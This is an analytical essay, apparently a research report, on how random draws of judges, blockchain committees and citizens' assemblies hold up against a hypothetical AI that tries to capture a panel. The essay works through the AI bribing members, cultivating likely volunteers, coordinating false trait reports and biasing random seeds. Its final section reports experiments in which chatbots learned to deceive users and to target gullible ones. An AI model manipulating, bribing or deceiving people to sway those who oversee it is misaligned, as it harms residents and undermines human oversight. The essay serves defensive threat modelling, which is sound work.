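There is little evidence for Cinquanta's fear. If judges were trading votes, they should favour skaters from the countries of the other judges on the panel. Liu and Shen find no clear sign of this in total scores once they account for skaters' form. They find a small effect in the marks for composition, presentation and skating skills, but courtesy towards colleagues could also explain it. They also find that judges mark strategically to help skaters from their own country. For example, judges mark down close rivals, but stop once their compatriot has skated and is out of contention.

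The ISU still uses a lottery at major championships, but it now draws the judges before they mark anything. It draws thirteen federations for each discipline, each of which nominates a judge, and then draws nine of the thirteen judges for the first segment. The other four automatically judge the second segment, one to three days later, and a further draw fills the remaining five seats from the first nine. Anyone who wants to influence the second panel therefore knows four of its members as soon as the first panel is drawn.

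These rules allowed 90,090 combinations of panels for the ice dance at the 2026 Olympics. A French couple beat an American couple by 0.46 points in the rhythm dance and by 0.97 in the free dance. The French judge was drawn for both segments and the American judge only for the free dance. Liu and Shen rescored the event under every combination, using estimates of each federation's bias to stand in for judges who had not sat. The gold medallist changed in 45% to 57% of the combinations. In a separate simulation with no bias, honest disagreement between judges changed the winner about a third of the time. In the men's and pairs events, where the champions won by more than ten points, no redraw changed the winner.

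A fair draw among biased judges thus gave each country a fair chance of benefiting from the bias, but a couple could still lose because of it. Liu and Shen recommend removing the leading skaters' federations from the judging panel before the draw where possible, as the ISU already does for the technical officials who identify each jump and spin. Otherwise, they would seat judges from all the contending federations or from none.

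## Cryptographic committees: members who stay unknown until they have voted

A secret draw stops protecting its panel once somebody who has seen the result leaks it. Cryptographers have designed lotteries in which nobody holds a list of the winners. Each winner is the only person who knows they have won until their vote arrives.

They needed such lotteries for digital currencies that no bank runs. Users' computers have to agree on each new batch of payments, called a block, before it joins the shared record, or blockchain. Getting millions of users to agree is slow, so a small committee can decide for everyone. But an attacker who could never take over most of the users' computers might easily take over the committee's.

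Chen and Micali (2016), in *Algorand*, designed a currency to withstand an attacker who can instantly take control of any user at any time and coordinate everyone it controls. Cryptographers call such an attacker adaptive, because it picks its targets after it sees who matters. The attacker's main limit is that honest users must own more than two-thirds of the money. Athens' morning draw would fail against this attacker, which could take control of the jurors as they walked from the allotment machine to the court.

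### A lottery that each user runs alone

Every user has a secret key and a matching public key that anyone can look up. The lottery uses a verifiable random function, a calculation that turns an input and a secret key into a random-looking number and a proof. Nobody can predict the number without the secret key, but anyone can check it using the proof and the public key. Each key gives only one valid number for each input, so a user who dislikes the result can't try again.

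Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, in *Algorand*, a later paper on the same currency, built a working version and tested it with up to 500,000 simulated users. The draw works as follows:

1. The blockchain contains a public random number, the seed.
2. Each user's computer puts the seed and the name of a job, such as "committee member for the third vote on this block", through the function with its secret key.
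3. If the number is low enough, the user has a seat. To fill about 2,000 seats from ten million equal users, the cut-off would let through one number in 5,000.
4. The new member sends out a vote together with the proof of membership, and other users check the proof and count the vote.
5. Everyone runs the lottery again for the next vote, which produces a new committee.

Before the vote, an attacker looking for members "might as well corrupt random honest players". The attacker learns who a member is only when the member's vote is already spreading from computer to computer. Chen and Micali compare recalling the vote at that point to a government trying to retract a message that WikiLeaks has spread. The attacker could instead force the member to sign a second, conflicting vote, so members sign with a key that works once and then destroy it.

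The exposure time is therefore almost zero, even though members know they have been selected before they vote. It is slightly longer for a user who proposes a new block, because a block is too large to send in one piece. Gilad and colleagues concede that an attacker who reacted within a few seconds could cut the proposer off before the whole block has been sent.

A user's chance of a seat is proportional to the money in their account. If every account had an equal chance, an attacker could open a million accounts and fill the committee. A city with a reliable register of residents can instead give each person an equal chance.

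### How large the committee must be

Even if the attacker can't find the members, some of the users it has already corrupted will be drawn by chance. The table gives the chance that corrupted users hold a majority of a committee drawn at random from a large pool.

| Committee size | 20% of pool corrupted | 40% of pool corrupted | 55% of pool corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.2% | 25% | 63% |
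| 101 | 8 in a trillion | 2.1% | 84% |
| 1,001 | effectively zero | 8 in 100 billion | 99.9% |

Enlarging the committee helps only while corrupted users are a minority of the pool.

Algorand needs more than an honest majority. Gilad and colleagues assume that honest users own 80% of the money and set the expected committee size at 2,000, so a typical committee has about 1,600 honest members and 400 corrupted ones. A proposal needs more than 1,370 votes, which the honest members can normally supply on their own. Even if the corrupted members vote for two rival blocks at once and the honest members split evenly between them, each block gets only about 1,200 votes and neither passes. The chance of drawing a committee that fails either condition is about five in a billion.

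The risk has to be that small because Algorand draws several committees a minute. A city that draws one panel a year could accept a much higher risk. The required committee size rises steeply as the share of money held by honest users falls towards two-thirds.

### You only speak once

Algorand needs at least four rounds of messages to agree on a block. If one committee sent them all, the attacker could seize it after the first round. A new committee can take over each round because everything it needs is public.

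Gentry, Halevi and colleagues turned this into a general model in *YOSO*, short for "You Only Speak Once". The model separates a role, such as "third voter in round eight", from the machine that plays it. Each role sends only one message, so an attacker who takes over the machine afterwards gains nothing.

The model also covers calculations on private data, such as adding up salaries without revealing any of them. This is harder, because one committee has to pass secrets to the next without knowing who is on it. The new members can't identify themselves, since that would use up their only message. Gentry and colleagues describe an earlier solution, where a randomly drawn helper picks the next member and publishes a disguised version of that person's public key. Others can then send that member encrypted messages without knowing who it is.

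The drawback is that a corrupted helper compromises a seat just as a corrupted member does. If 20% of the pool is corrupted, 36% of the seats are compromised, and most seats are compromised once the corrupted share passes about 29%.

Some tasks can tolerate far more corruption. In *Minimizing the Use of the Honest Majority in YOSO MPC*, Bhadauria, Chiang and colleagues designed a system in which most committees need only one honest member, who can expose a false calculation by pointing to the error on a public noticeboard. The committee that unlocks the final result still needs an honest majority, and the noticeboard may need one too. This offers little help to a panel choosing between roads and buses, because one honest resident can show that the AI's bus figures don't add up but can't show that a vote for roads is wrong.

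### Choosing the seed

Anyone who can influence the seed can influence who is drawn. Chen and Micali explain that if Algorand derived its seed from the latest payments, an attacker with a thousandth of the money could keep adding small payments between its own accounts until the seed put one of those accounts in charge of the next block.

Chen and Micali have the user in charge, known as the leader, sign the old seed, and they derive the new seed from that signature. Each leader can produce only one valid signature, so it can't try several to get a seed it prefers. A dishonest leader can still sabotage its own block, which triggers a substitute seed, so it has at least two seeds to choose from. Chen and Micali calculate that if 80% of users are honest, the leader will still be honest more than 74% of the time. Users must also have joined well before the seed appears, or an attacker could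 create new keys until one of them won.

Ethereum, another digital currency, has a weaker scheme called RANDAO. It divides time into periods of 32 slots and draws a user, called the proposer, to add a block in each slot. Every block mixes its proposer's signature into a running seed, which later selects another 32 proposers. A proposer can't alter the signature but can keep it out of the seed by refusing to publish the block. This matters most at the end of a period, when no later signature will change the result, so the weakness is called the last-revealer problem.

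*Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who holds the last two slots. The attacker can publish both blocks, only the first, only the second or neither, and can work out in advance which proposers each choice would select. An attacker with the last $k$ slots has $2^k$ seeds to choose from. Alpturer and Weinberg calculated that with the best possible strategy, a user with 10% of the money staked in Ethereum fills 10.19% of the slots, and one with 20% fills 20.68%.

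These gains are small because an attacker seldom holds the last few slots and loses income on every block it withholds. They can grow when the blocks are worth more. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, found a stronger incentive to cheat if part of the income from a skipped block passes to the next one, or if consecutive blocks are worth more than the same number of separate blocks. A holder of the last slots who has no interest in the outcome can also sell the choice of seed. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a program for auctioning it to the highest bidders.

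A citizens' panel could be much more sensitive to the seed, because one draw decides the outcome. In the town of 10,000 where 48% of residents favour roads, a random panel of 101 has a 34% chance of a roads majority. If an AI knew how every resident leaned and could choose between two random panels, at least one would have a roads majority 57% of the time. With four panels, that rises to 81%.

One defence is for each contributor to publish a sealed version of their number first and open it later. Nobody can then change a number after seeing the others, but somebody can still refuse to open theirs. Alpturer and Weinberg note that an earlier version of RANDAO used sealed numbers and left attackers in much the same position. A stronger defence is for each contributor to share out pieces of their sealed number beforehand, so that the others can reconstruct it if the contributor doesn't open it.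 Gentry and colleagues show that single-message committees can produce an unbiased coin toss along these lines, provided that most members of each committee are honest.

Another defence is a delay function, a calculation that takes a known minimum time no matter how many computers work on it. Its answer is quick to check. If contributions close at noon and the calculation takes an hour, the last contributor must decide whether to take part without knowing whom the seed will pick. The delay needs a wide margin, since an AI with faster hardware than the organisers expected might get the answer before noon.

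The city could also combine several sources, such as sealed numbers from rival parties and a public draw of numbered balls. Only one of the sources needs to be random, but only if nobody can choose or withhold a number after seeing the others. Otherwise, whoever draws the balls last could influence the result, as Venice feared the boy who drew its lots might. The city should close its register of residents before any numbers are submitted or drawn, because adding a name or reordering the list could change who is chosen.

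For Ethereum, Alpturer and colleagues find that longer periods reduce the gains from manipulation, and that heavy enough fines for blocks missed near the end of a period can make honest behavior the best strategy. Fines work less well on an AI that spends the city's money instead of its own.

### People who have to meet

An Algorand member's computer works for a few seconds and sends a message of about 200 bytes. A panel member has to read evidence, question witnesses and argue with other residents, perhaps for several days, and everyone knows who she is once she asks her first question in public.

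The organisers also have to contact her. *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* notes that someone watching a network can identify the receiver of a message as well as its sender. An invitation letter creates the same risk, particularly if the AI runs the city's mail system.

Chaum's proposal for voting by random sample comes closer to keeping human voters hidden. *Random Sample Voting* (2022) describes how organisers post paper ballots to voters, who vote online, and how anyone can check that nobody rigged the selection. Chaum reports that the Council of Europe has used the system, with uncounted decoy ballots, in a binding election. But the system suits people who decide alone at home.

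A city could change committees as Algorand does. One panel would question the AI in public, and a second, drawn afterwards, would read the record and vote the same day. The voters would be harder for the AI to reach, but much like Athenian jurors, they would have taken no part in the discussion.

The assumption of an honest pool is harder to replace. In these systems, an honest user is someone whose computer follows the instructions, and the proofs don't cover what that user wants. Residents whom the AI has won over through broad influence break no rule when they vote for roads. If they make up 55% of the pool, a secret draw of 1,001 people will almost certainly produce the result the AI wants.

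### Members who advertise their seats

A member hidden from everyone else can still come forward. *PoSAT* (2020) warns that in a lottery with private results, a user who knows about a future win can advertise it on a black market. Its remedy is to keep winners from learning their role until they have to act.

Algorand, as Gilad and colleagues built it, leaves some room for this. It uses the same seed to draw committees for up to 1,000 blocks, so users can work out in advance which committees they will sit on. At 22 seconds a block, this gives them up to six hours' notice.

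Shortening the notice can weaken security. In *Proof-of-Stake Longest Chain Protocols*, Bagaria, Dembo and colleagues (2019) studied currencies that choose block proposers according to the money they hold. Existing designs of one common type were provably secure only if proposers were predictable long in advance, which invites bribery. Bagaria and colleagues proved that a design about as unpredictable as Bitcoin is safe if the attacker has less than about 27% of the money. They also proposed designs that tolerate an attacker with up to half, but these give proposers a little notice.

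People need more notice than computers. A resident who must arrange childcare for a weekend has to learn of her seat before she votes, and in the meantime she may tell her family, her employer or the AI.

### Offers that find their own members

Secrecy also fails against open offers, such as the AI's promise to resurface every future panel member's street. A briber in Algorand can advertise a payment to any member who votes for a particular block, and members will identify themselves to collect it. They can prove their votes to the briber because the proof and signature that make a vote count also show who cast it and how.

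Normally a member might doubt that the briber will pay. On a blockchain, a program can hold the money and release it automatically once the vote appears, so neither side has to trust the other.

Economic models of bribery suggest that such wide offers are effective. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff study a buyer who doesn't know how strongly each member dislikes a proposal. When members vote at the same time, the cheapest way to guarantee success is to bribe at least 50% more members than the number of votes required. On a panel of 101, where 51 votes are required, that means bribing at least 77 members, and an offer to whoever serves covers all 101.

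Algorand's security proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that honest users stay honest. Gilad and colleagues leave the design of incentives to future work. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) instead assumes that every user follows their own interest, and that bribers pay in ordinary money such as dollars, which keeps its value even if news of the attack makes the digital currency collapse. If everyone would accept a large enough bribe, one open offer can corrupt far more than a third of the pool. It takes effect only after the draw, when the briber needs to pay only the winners.

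The best defence is to leave members unable to prove that they served. Parkes, Tylkin and Xia, in *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots*, study decoy ballots like those in Chaum's proposal. If the organisers send out ten decoys for every real ballot, a buyer who can't tell them apart pays for eleven votes to get one that counts. But if members can prove that they served, as they can in Algorand, the buyer can pay only those who do.

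A secret ballot has a similar effect on a panel that meets in person. The AI can no longer pay for individual votes, but it can still reward all the members if roads win. In an evenly divided city, a member of a panel of 101 has about an 8% chance of deciding the result, so a reward that depends on the result would have to be about 625 to tempt her as much as 50 for her own vote. Paying that to all 101 members would cost about 63,000, far less than the million the AI stands to gain. Dal Bó likewise found that a briber can no longer capture a committee for free when it can tie payments only to cruder outcomes, though it may still be able to buy one.

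The AI might not have to announce the reward. If past members' streets improved after every vote for roads, new members could infer that the AI rewards such votes. The city could keep members' names from the AI after the vote as well as before it, and have auditors compare repairs on members' streets with repairs elsewhere.

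## Citizens' assemblies: who can be drawn and with what chance

Citizens' assemblies are panels of residents who study a public question, discuss it and vote on recommendations. Most people invited to join one decline, whereas in a digital currency anyone who leaves the program running takes part in every lottery. The organisers of an assembly usually hold two lotteries, one to decide whom to invite and another to fill the seats from those who accept. By the second lottery, a pool of millions may have shrunk to a few hundred volunteers.

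### From millions of residents to 100 seats

In April 2024 the universities of Zurich and Geneva invited about 22,000 people in Switzerland to register for a national citizens' assembly, which later discussed the rising cost of healthcare. *Sortition*, Citizens' Assembly 2025's account of how it chose its members, reports that the names came from the Federal Statistical Office and that anyone over 16 was eligible, whatever their citizenship. Of those invited, 2,004 (about 9%) registered, and on 25 June the organisers drew 100 of them.

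Roughly 7.5 million people over 16 live in Switzerland, so the pool shrank as follows.

| Stage | People | People per seat |
|---|---|---|
| Residents over 16 | about 7.5 million | 75,000 |
| Invited | about 22,000 | 220 |
| Registered | 2,004 | 20 |
| Drawn | 100 | 1 |

The last column gives the ratio $N/k$ from the worked model. A late draw divides the value of changing one person's mind by this ratio. It had fallen from 75,000 to 20 by the second lottery, not far above the Athenian courts' 12.

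Most assemblies attract fewer volunteers. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, put typical response rates at 2% to 5%. In Lexington, Kentucky, 10,000 postcards brought in 341 applicants for 36 seats, according to WEKU's *Lottery selects Lexington’s first civic assembly* (2026). The paper *invited but not selected* describes a Brussels panel on transport for which 8,000 invitations brought in 377 volunteers for 40 seats. Both assemblies had between nine and ten volunteers per seat. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes an even smaller pool, in which local organisations recruited five to ten candidates for each place on a map and an algorithm chose one of them.

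How much this weakens the protection depends on when the AI stops acting and what it can find out. If it finishes its work before the letters go out, it faces the whole population and can only guess who would accept. Even if it guessed perfectly, it would still face about 680,000 people in the Swiss case, or 6,800 per seat. If it is still at work when the letters go out and can see the addresses, the ratio drops to 220 per seat, and a leaked list of registrations cuts it to 20. The invitation lottery therefore has to take place after the AI has finished its work. If a city posts its letters in October and draws the panel in December, an AI that runs its mail system has two months to cultivate the people invited.

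The invitation list can also narrow the pool before anybody declines. In Germany, municipalities hold residents' contact details, so organisers can invite people from only a limited number of towns. In *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, Gölz, Maly and colleagues designed ways of choosing the towns that still give every resident an equal chance before the towns are drawn. But an AI that learned early which towns had been drawn could ignore the rest of the country. According to the *Civic Assembly FAQ* of the City of Raleigh, North Carolina, the city sends invitations to 10,000 random utility customers, which presumably leaves out people whose landlord or housemate pays the bill.

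Assembly members can be exposed to outside influence for months between the draw and the final vote. The Swiss members first met in November 2024, almost five months after the draw, and held their final vote on 30 March 2025, after three weekends and several online meetings. Bevölkerungsrat 2025's *Medienmappe* (2025), the press pack for the last weekend, lists nine newspaper portraits of participants that had already appeared. Lexington was quicker, drawing its panel in late January 2026 and finishing voting by the end of March, according to WEKU's *Lexington civic assembly finalizes resolutions after month-long process* (2026). Mehr Demokratie's *France draws lots again* reports that organisers of a new French assembly called about 200,000 random telephone numbers to find 150 members, and that the assembly will sit from September 2026 to February 2027.

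### Quotas and the rare volunteer

People who accept an invitation differ from those who don't. In Switzerland, men, regular voters and people with more education were more likely to register, according to Citizens' Assembly 2025's *Composition*. A plain lottery among the volunteers would have reproduced this imbalance, so the organisers used stratified selection, a lottery with quotas that make the panel resemble the population, in this case by age, gender, education, political orientation, voting frequency and place of residence. This corrected most of the imbalance, although people who had left school after the compulsory years remained slightly underrepresented.

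Quotas make volunteers' chances of being drawn unequal, sometimes extremely so. Petaluma, California, convened a panel in 2022 to advise on the future of its fairgrounds. The official table, *2022 Petaluma Fairgrounds Advisory Panel Process Demographics* (2022), shows that people aged 16 to 24 made up 12.1% of residents, 1.2% of those who responded to the invitation and 8% of the first panel. People aged 65 to 74 made up 24.2% of respondents and 16.7% of that panel. A respondent aged 16 to 24 was therefore nearly ten times as likely to get a seat as one aged 65 to 74.

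Suppose the transport panel has 40 seats and 400 volunteers, so the average volunteer has a 10% chance of serving. The quotas reserve eight seats for people under 30 without a degree, and only ten such people have volunteered. Each of the ten has an 80% chance of serving, while the other 390 volunteers compete for 32 seats and have a chance of about 8.2%. If the AI wins over all ten, it gains eight votes, a fifth of the panel. To expect eight votes from the other volunteers, it would have to win over about 98 of them. Anyone who knows the quotas and can see who has volunteered can work out which people are most worth cultivating.

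The AI learns much less from the quotas alone. Eight seats out of 40 is the group's fair share if it makes up a fifth of the town, so before anybody volunteers, a typical member is as likely to serve as any other resident. If a town of 10,000 invites everyone, 1,990 of the group's 2,000 members will not accept. The AI gains nothing by repairing the street of a young person who won't volunteer. It would do better to look for the few young people who fill in council surveys, since they are more likely to accept, and an AI that handles the surveys has a good idea of who they are.

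Each additional quota makes such people rarer. Lexington's assembly matched its 36 members to the city on nine traits, including income, housing and political affiliation, its organiser told WUKY (2026). A volunteer who is unusual in several ways may be the only one who can complete a valid panel.

### Making the chances as equal as the quotas allow

Older selection software filled a panel one person at a time, picking at random from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. It usually found a valid panel, which is computationally hard, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

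Software by Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues builds a list of valid panels and gives each a probability, so that the volunteers' chances are as equal as the quotas allow. It then draws one panel from the list. There are far too many possible panels to list them all, but the researchers showed that a small number is always enough. The software starts with a few panels and works out the fairest lottery over them. It then finds the valid panel that would improve fairness most, adds it to the list and repeats the calculation. When no further panel would help, the lottery is provably the fairest possible.

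There are several ways to measure how equal a set of chances is. The version organisers adopted, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Flanigan and colleagues compared it with the older software on data from ten real assemblies, five of which appear here.

| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older software | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
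|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten assemblies, the older software gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. Under LEXIMIN, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had between 26% and 65% of the average chance. In a typical assembly, the older software gave 46% of volunteers a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone.

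With a late draw, an AI can therefore no longer safely ignore a large part of the volunteer pool. But an AI choosing whom to court would focus on the people most likely to be drawn, and LEXIMIN does little to limit their chances. It will let one volunteer's chance rise to 100% if that raises another's from 2% to 3%.

### Volunteers who misstate their traits

Organisers have to take volunteers' word for many of the traits they set quotas on. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when volunteers lie about them to improve their chances of selection.

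In their example, a ten-person panel on climate policy reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change, a fifth of the population, and eight for everyone else. Of 100 volunteers, only four are less concerned. A concerned volunteer who answers honestly has 8 chances in 96, or about 8%. One who claims to be less concerned joins a group of five competing for two seats and has a 40% chance. If the liar is drawn, the less concerned lose one of their two seats. The volunteer needs no inside information to do this, because anyone could guess that people who worry less about the climate seldom volunteer to discuss it.

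Under LEXIMIN, a single lie can raise a volunteer's chance from zero to 100%, however large the pool. Suppose a transport panel must be half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and also half bus users and half drivers. The volunteers include left-leaning bus users, right-leaning drivers and a great many left-leaning drivers, but no right-leaning bus users. No left-leaning driver can serve, because each would need a right-leaning bus user on the panel to balance the numbers. Then one of these drivers claims to be a right-leaning bus user. A panel can now include one of the other left-leaning drivers, but only if it also includes the liar. Those other drivers have the lowest chances, and LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances as far as possible, so it puts the liar on every panel.

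Flanigan, Liang and colleagues proved that no algorithm of the type they studied can remove the incentive to lie. With $n$ volunteers and $k$ seats, there are always pools in which a lie gains at least some constant multiple of $k/n$. An algorithm that keeps the highest chance as low as possible limits the gain to this rate, so lying gains less as the pool grows. But it often gives some people no chance at all, and did so to at least one volunteer in each of the eight real pools they tested. *Maximally Random Sortition* makes the same criticism, and adds that their analysis requires the panel to match the quotas only on average, whereas organisers treat quotas as fixed limits.

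A later algorithm controls both ends. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, call it Goldilocks, because it tries to give nobody too much chance or too little. It chooses the lottery that minimises

$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{\text{average chance}}+\gamma\,\frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{lowest chance}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much weight to put on the lowest chance and is normally 1.

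They also proved that there is a limit to combining the two aims. If an algorithm guarantees every volunteer a chance of about $z$, there are pools in which $c$ people who lie together can raise one member's chance by about $cz$, so a higher guarantee gives liars more to gain. Goldilocks is a compromise between the two aims. When every combination of traits is common among the volunteers, $c$ liars can raise one member's chance by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{c}/n$, compared with $c/n$ in LEXIMIN's worst cases. If a tenth of all volunteers lie together, quadrupling the pool halves the Goldilocks limit but does not reduce the gain in LEXIMIN's worst cases.

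In tests on data from nine real assemblies, Goldilocks kept the highest and lowest chances of selection within 10% of the best possible in seven. In one of the other two, its highest chance was 1.38 times the best possible, compared with 3.5 times for LEXIMIN. But in four of the nine, the quotas guaranteed at least one volunteer a seat whichever algorithm was used. An AI that could identify that person would know one member of the panel before the draw. No algorithm helps in the example of 400 volunteers either, because eight seats have to be filled from only ten people.

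Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that people who misreport their traits usually claim to belong to a marginalised group, choose traits that are hard to check and act alone. An AI could coordinate the misreporting by telling thousands of sympathetic residents which answers would raise their chance of selection, or by publicising that the panel was short of right-leaning bus users.

### Who accepts the invitation

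An AI can also change the panel without changing anybody's opinion, by influencing who volunteers. Suppose the town of 10,000, where 48% of residents favour roads, invites everyone to volunteer. If 4% of each side accept and the town draws 101 members from the 400 volunteers without quotas, roads supporters have about a 32% chance of a majority. Now suppose the AI sends reminders about smooth roads that raise acceptance among roads supporters from 4% to 5%. This adds only 48 volunteers, but it raises roads supporters' share of the pool to almost 54% and their chance of a majority to about 79%. In the worked model, the AI had to change 500 minds to get a slightly smaller effect.

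Low response rates cause this sensitivity. When 96% of people decline, a small change in who accepts can outweigh a real difference in public opinion. If service were universal, reminders would have no effect.

A quota on opinion would help. If the town required 48 or 49 of the 101 members to favour roads, 48 extra volunteers would change only their own chances of being drawn. The Swiss organisers did something similar with political orientation. But opinions are the hardest trait for organisers to check, so roads supporters could claim to support buses. A quota on the question the panel is to decide would also nearly fix the initial vote in advance, and the organisers would have to base the quota on a survey, which the AI could also try to influence.

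In the Global Citizens' Assembly, an AI could also influence selection through a local organisation that finds the five to ten candidates. Influencing that organisation may be easier than influencing the candidates, and the later random choice among them would not undo its effect.

The government of Jersey advertised for people to serve on a 17-member panel on a new hospital and received 154 applications. It then removed any applicant who might have been under "outside influence", including people who had already expressed a view on where the hospital should go. Bailiwick Express' *government takes new approach selecting peoples panels* reports that the island's parliamentary scrutiny body criticised the process. Screening like this would not catch a resident whom an AI had won over privately. It also gives officials a say in who may serve, which a lottery is supposed to prevent.

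Members can also drop out after the draw, and an AI that could not choose the panel might still make service inconvenient for its critics. Petaluma replaced some of its first members with alternates. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes choosing a panel that should still match the population after the expected dropouts, without a reserve list. This protects the quotas against chance dropouts, but someone who drove out particular members could make the predictions of who will leave wrong.

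### Remedies and what they cost

Compulsory service, as for trial juries, would do most to preserve a large $N$. Nobody could choose whether to join the pool, so the AI could not influence that choice or guess who was willing. *Algorithms for fair, manipulation-robust, and transparent sortition*, a talk summary from the investment firm a16z crypto, notes that most modern lotteries can't compel people, which is why a plain draw would reproduce the volunteers' bias. With compulsion, a plain draw would be fair, though a small panel could still be unrepresentative. If young people are 12% of residents, about one in eight 40-person panels would have two or fewer of them, instead of the expected five. Quotas could prevent this and would barely alter anyone's chance, because nobody had opted out. But compulsion would make people give up several weekends against their will. A city would have to excuse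 carers and the seriously ill, and every ground for exemption would bring back some self-selection.

A larger volunteer pool is less intrusive. In the example of 400, doubling the pool would give 20 young volunteers without a degree for eight seats, lowering their chance from 80% to 40%. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues expect that doubling today's pools would substantially reduce the reward for lying, but the effect depends on the algorithm. When they copied the volunteers in their real datasets until there were at least 100 for every seat, LEXIMIN remained about as easy to manipulate. A larger pool also costs more, since recruiting ten times as many volunteers takes roughly ten times as many letters, and it will be just as unrepresentative as a small one.

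Organisers can instead try to recruit the people who usually decline. Lexington paid its members and gave them stipends for childcare and transport. DemocracyNext's *before the assembly*, a guide for organisers, recommends such support and accepts that inviting more people from certain groups may sometimes be desirable. If 40 young people without a degree volunteered instead of ten, each would have a 20% chance of serving. Recruiting more volunteers this way makes the assembly more representative and its members harder to predict, but it does both only if the extra invitations go out after the AI has finished its work, because the AI could otherwise learn from them where the likely members live.

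Dropping the quotas that are furthest out of line with the volunteer pool also evens out the chances, as Flanigan, Liang and colleagues point out. Without a quota, the ten young volunteers would each have a 10% chance like everyone else, so they would fill one seat on average instead of eight, although young people make up a fifth of the town. The city would be giving up representation for the people least likely to be heard otherwise.

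Keeping the quotas secret provides little protection. Organisers usually base quotas on census figures, and the lists of past volunteers show which groups are scarce, so an AI could reconstruct most of the quotas. Secrecy would also prevent residents from checking whether the organisers had chosen quotas to favour a particular result. A better compromise is to fix the quotas in a sealed document before anyone registers and open it on the day of the draw.

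Public lotteries raise the same conflict between openness and protection. *100 people drawn for the Citizens' Assembly 2025* (Schwab, 2024) describes the Swiss draw. The organisers had calculated 999 possible panels, and a member of parliament and two professors each drew a ball to produce the number 240. A screen then displayed 100 personal codes, and at least one person in the hall found that they had been chosen. At a similar draw in Michigan, volunteers could see how many of 1,000 panels they and everybody else were on. This openness is excellent evidence that the draw is fair, but an AI that could match the codes to names would know exactly whom to cultivate.

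The city can keep the public check and give up only the delay before the draw. In the tests by Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, LEXIMIN took at most 67 minutes on an ordinary 2017 laptop, so a city could calculate the panels, publish them and draw one in one day.

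## Experiments on AI influence: singling people out and persuading everyone

In the worked model, the AI can tell which residents to cultivate and can change their minds at a price. Researchers have tested both abilities since 2024. Some trained chatbots on their users' approval and found that the chatbots learned to single out people who are easy to sway. Others measured how far a conversation with a chatbot moves political opinions, and what it costs.

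### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies users liked and away from those they disliked.

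The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every setting, but within a few rounds it was doing things that training should have prevented. In one setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users gave it poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, it learned to encourage users who confided that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt somebody, because those users liked being encouraged.

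At first, every user in these settings rewarded bad behaviour. Real people differ, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users gullible and had the rest reward sensible advice. Even when only 2% were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from personal details in the conversation, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else proper advice. It could do this even when the details did not describe those users as gullible.

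In this experiment, the people who were easy to sway also gave the marks. In the city these are different groups, and a late draw hides only who will give the marks. Suppose 2% of the town of 10,000 are as easy to sway, and 48% of both these and the other residents favour roads. The AI could win over the hundred or so gullible supporters of buses without knowing who was going to serve. That would raise support for roads to 49% and its chance of a roads mandate from 34% to about 42%.

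A late draw prevents the AI from tailoring its conduct to the particular people who will judge it. Williams and colleagues describe a similar situation in ordinary AI training, where companies pay annotators to rate a chatbot's answers. The chatbot usually knows nothing about the individual annotator, so it can use only tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is an annotator who also chats with it, because the chatbot can pick up clues from what they write. A panel member who questioned the city's AI would give it the same kind of clues.

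The remedies the researchers tried did not work well. Standard safety examples hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started nudging users out of making them, which is harder to spot.

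Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. The chatbot trained with 2% gullible users scored about the same on these tests as it had before training. A city that checked a random sample of its AI's messages might see nothing wrong, because 98 messages in 100 would be fine.

These results all come from simulated users and conversations of one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried to train over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. An AI that cultivates residents in March for a vote in December would have to learn from results that arrive after a much longer delay, and the experiment gives no direct evidence that it would learn this.

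### Newer models with a hidden sales goal

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, looked for similar behaviour in 15 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google. They did not train the models to behave this way. They gave each model a sales goal, as a business might when it puts a chatbot on its website, and checked whether the model used customers' troubles to pursue that goal.

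In one case, an airline offers a customer a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and the customer, who mentions being very short of money, asks which to choose. Without instructions to promote the voucher, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it. To measure such behaviour, the researchers wrote two versions of each message that differed by one sentence, such as one saying that money was tight or that it was no problem.

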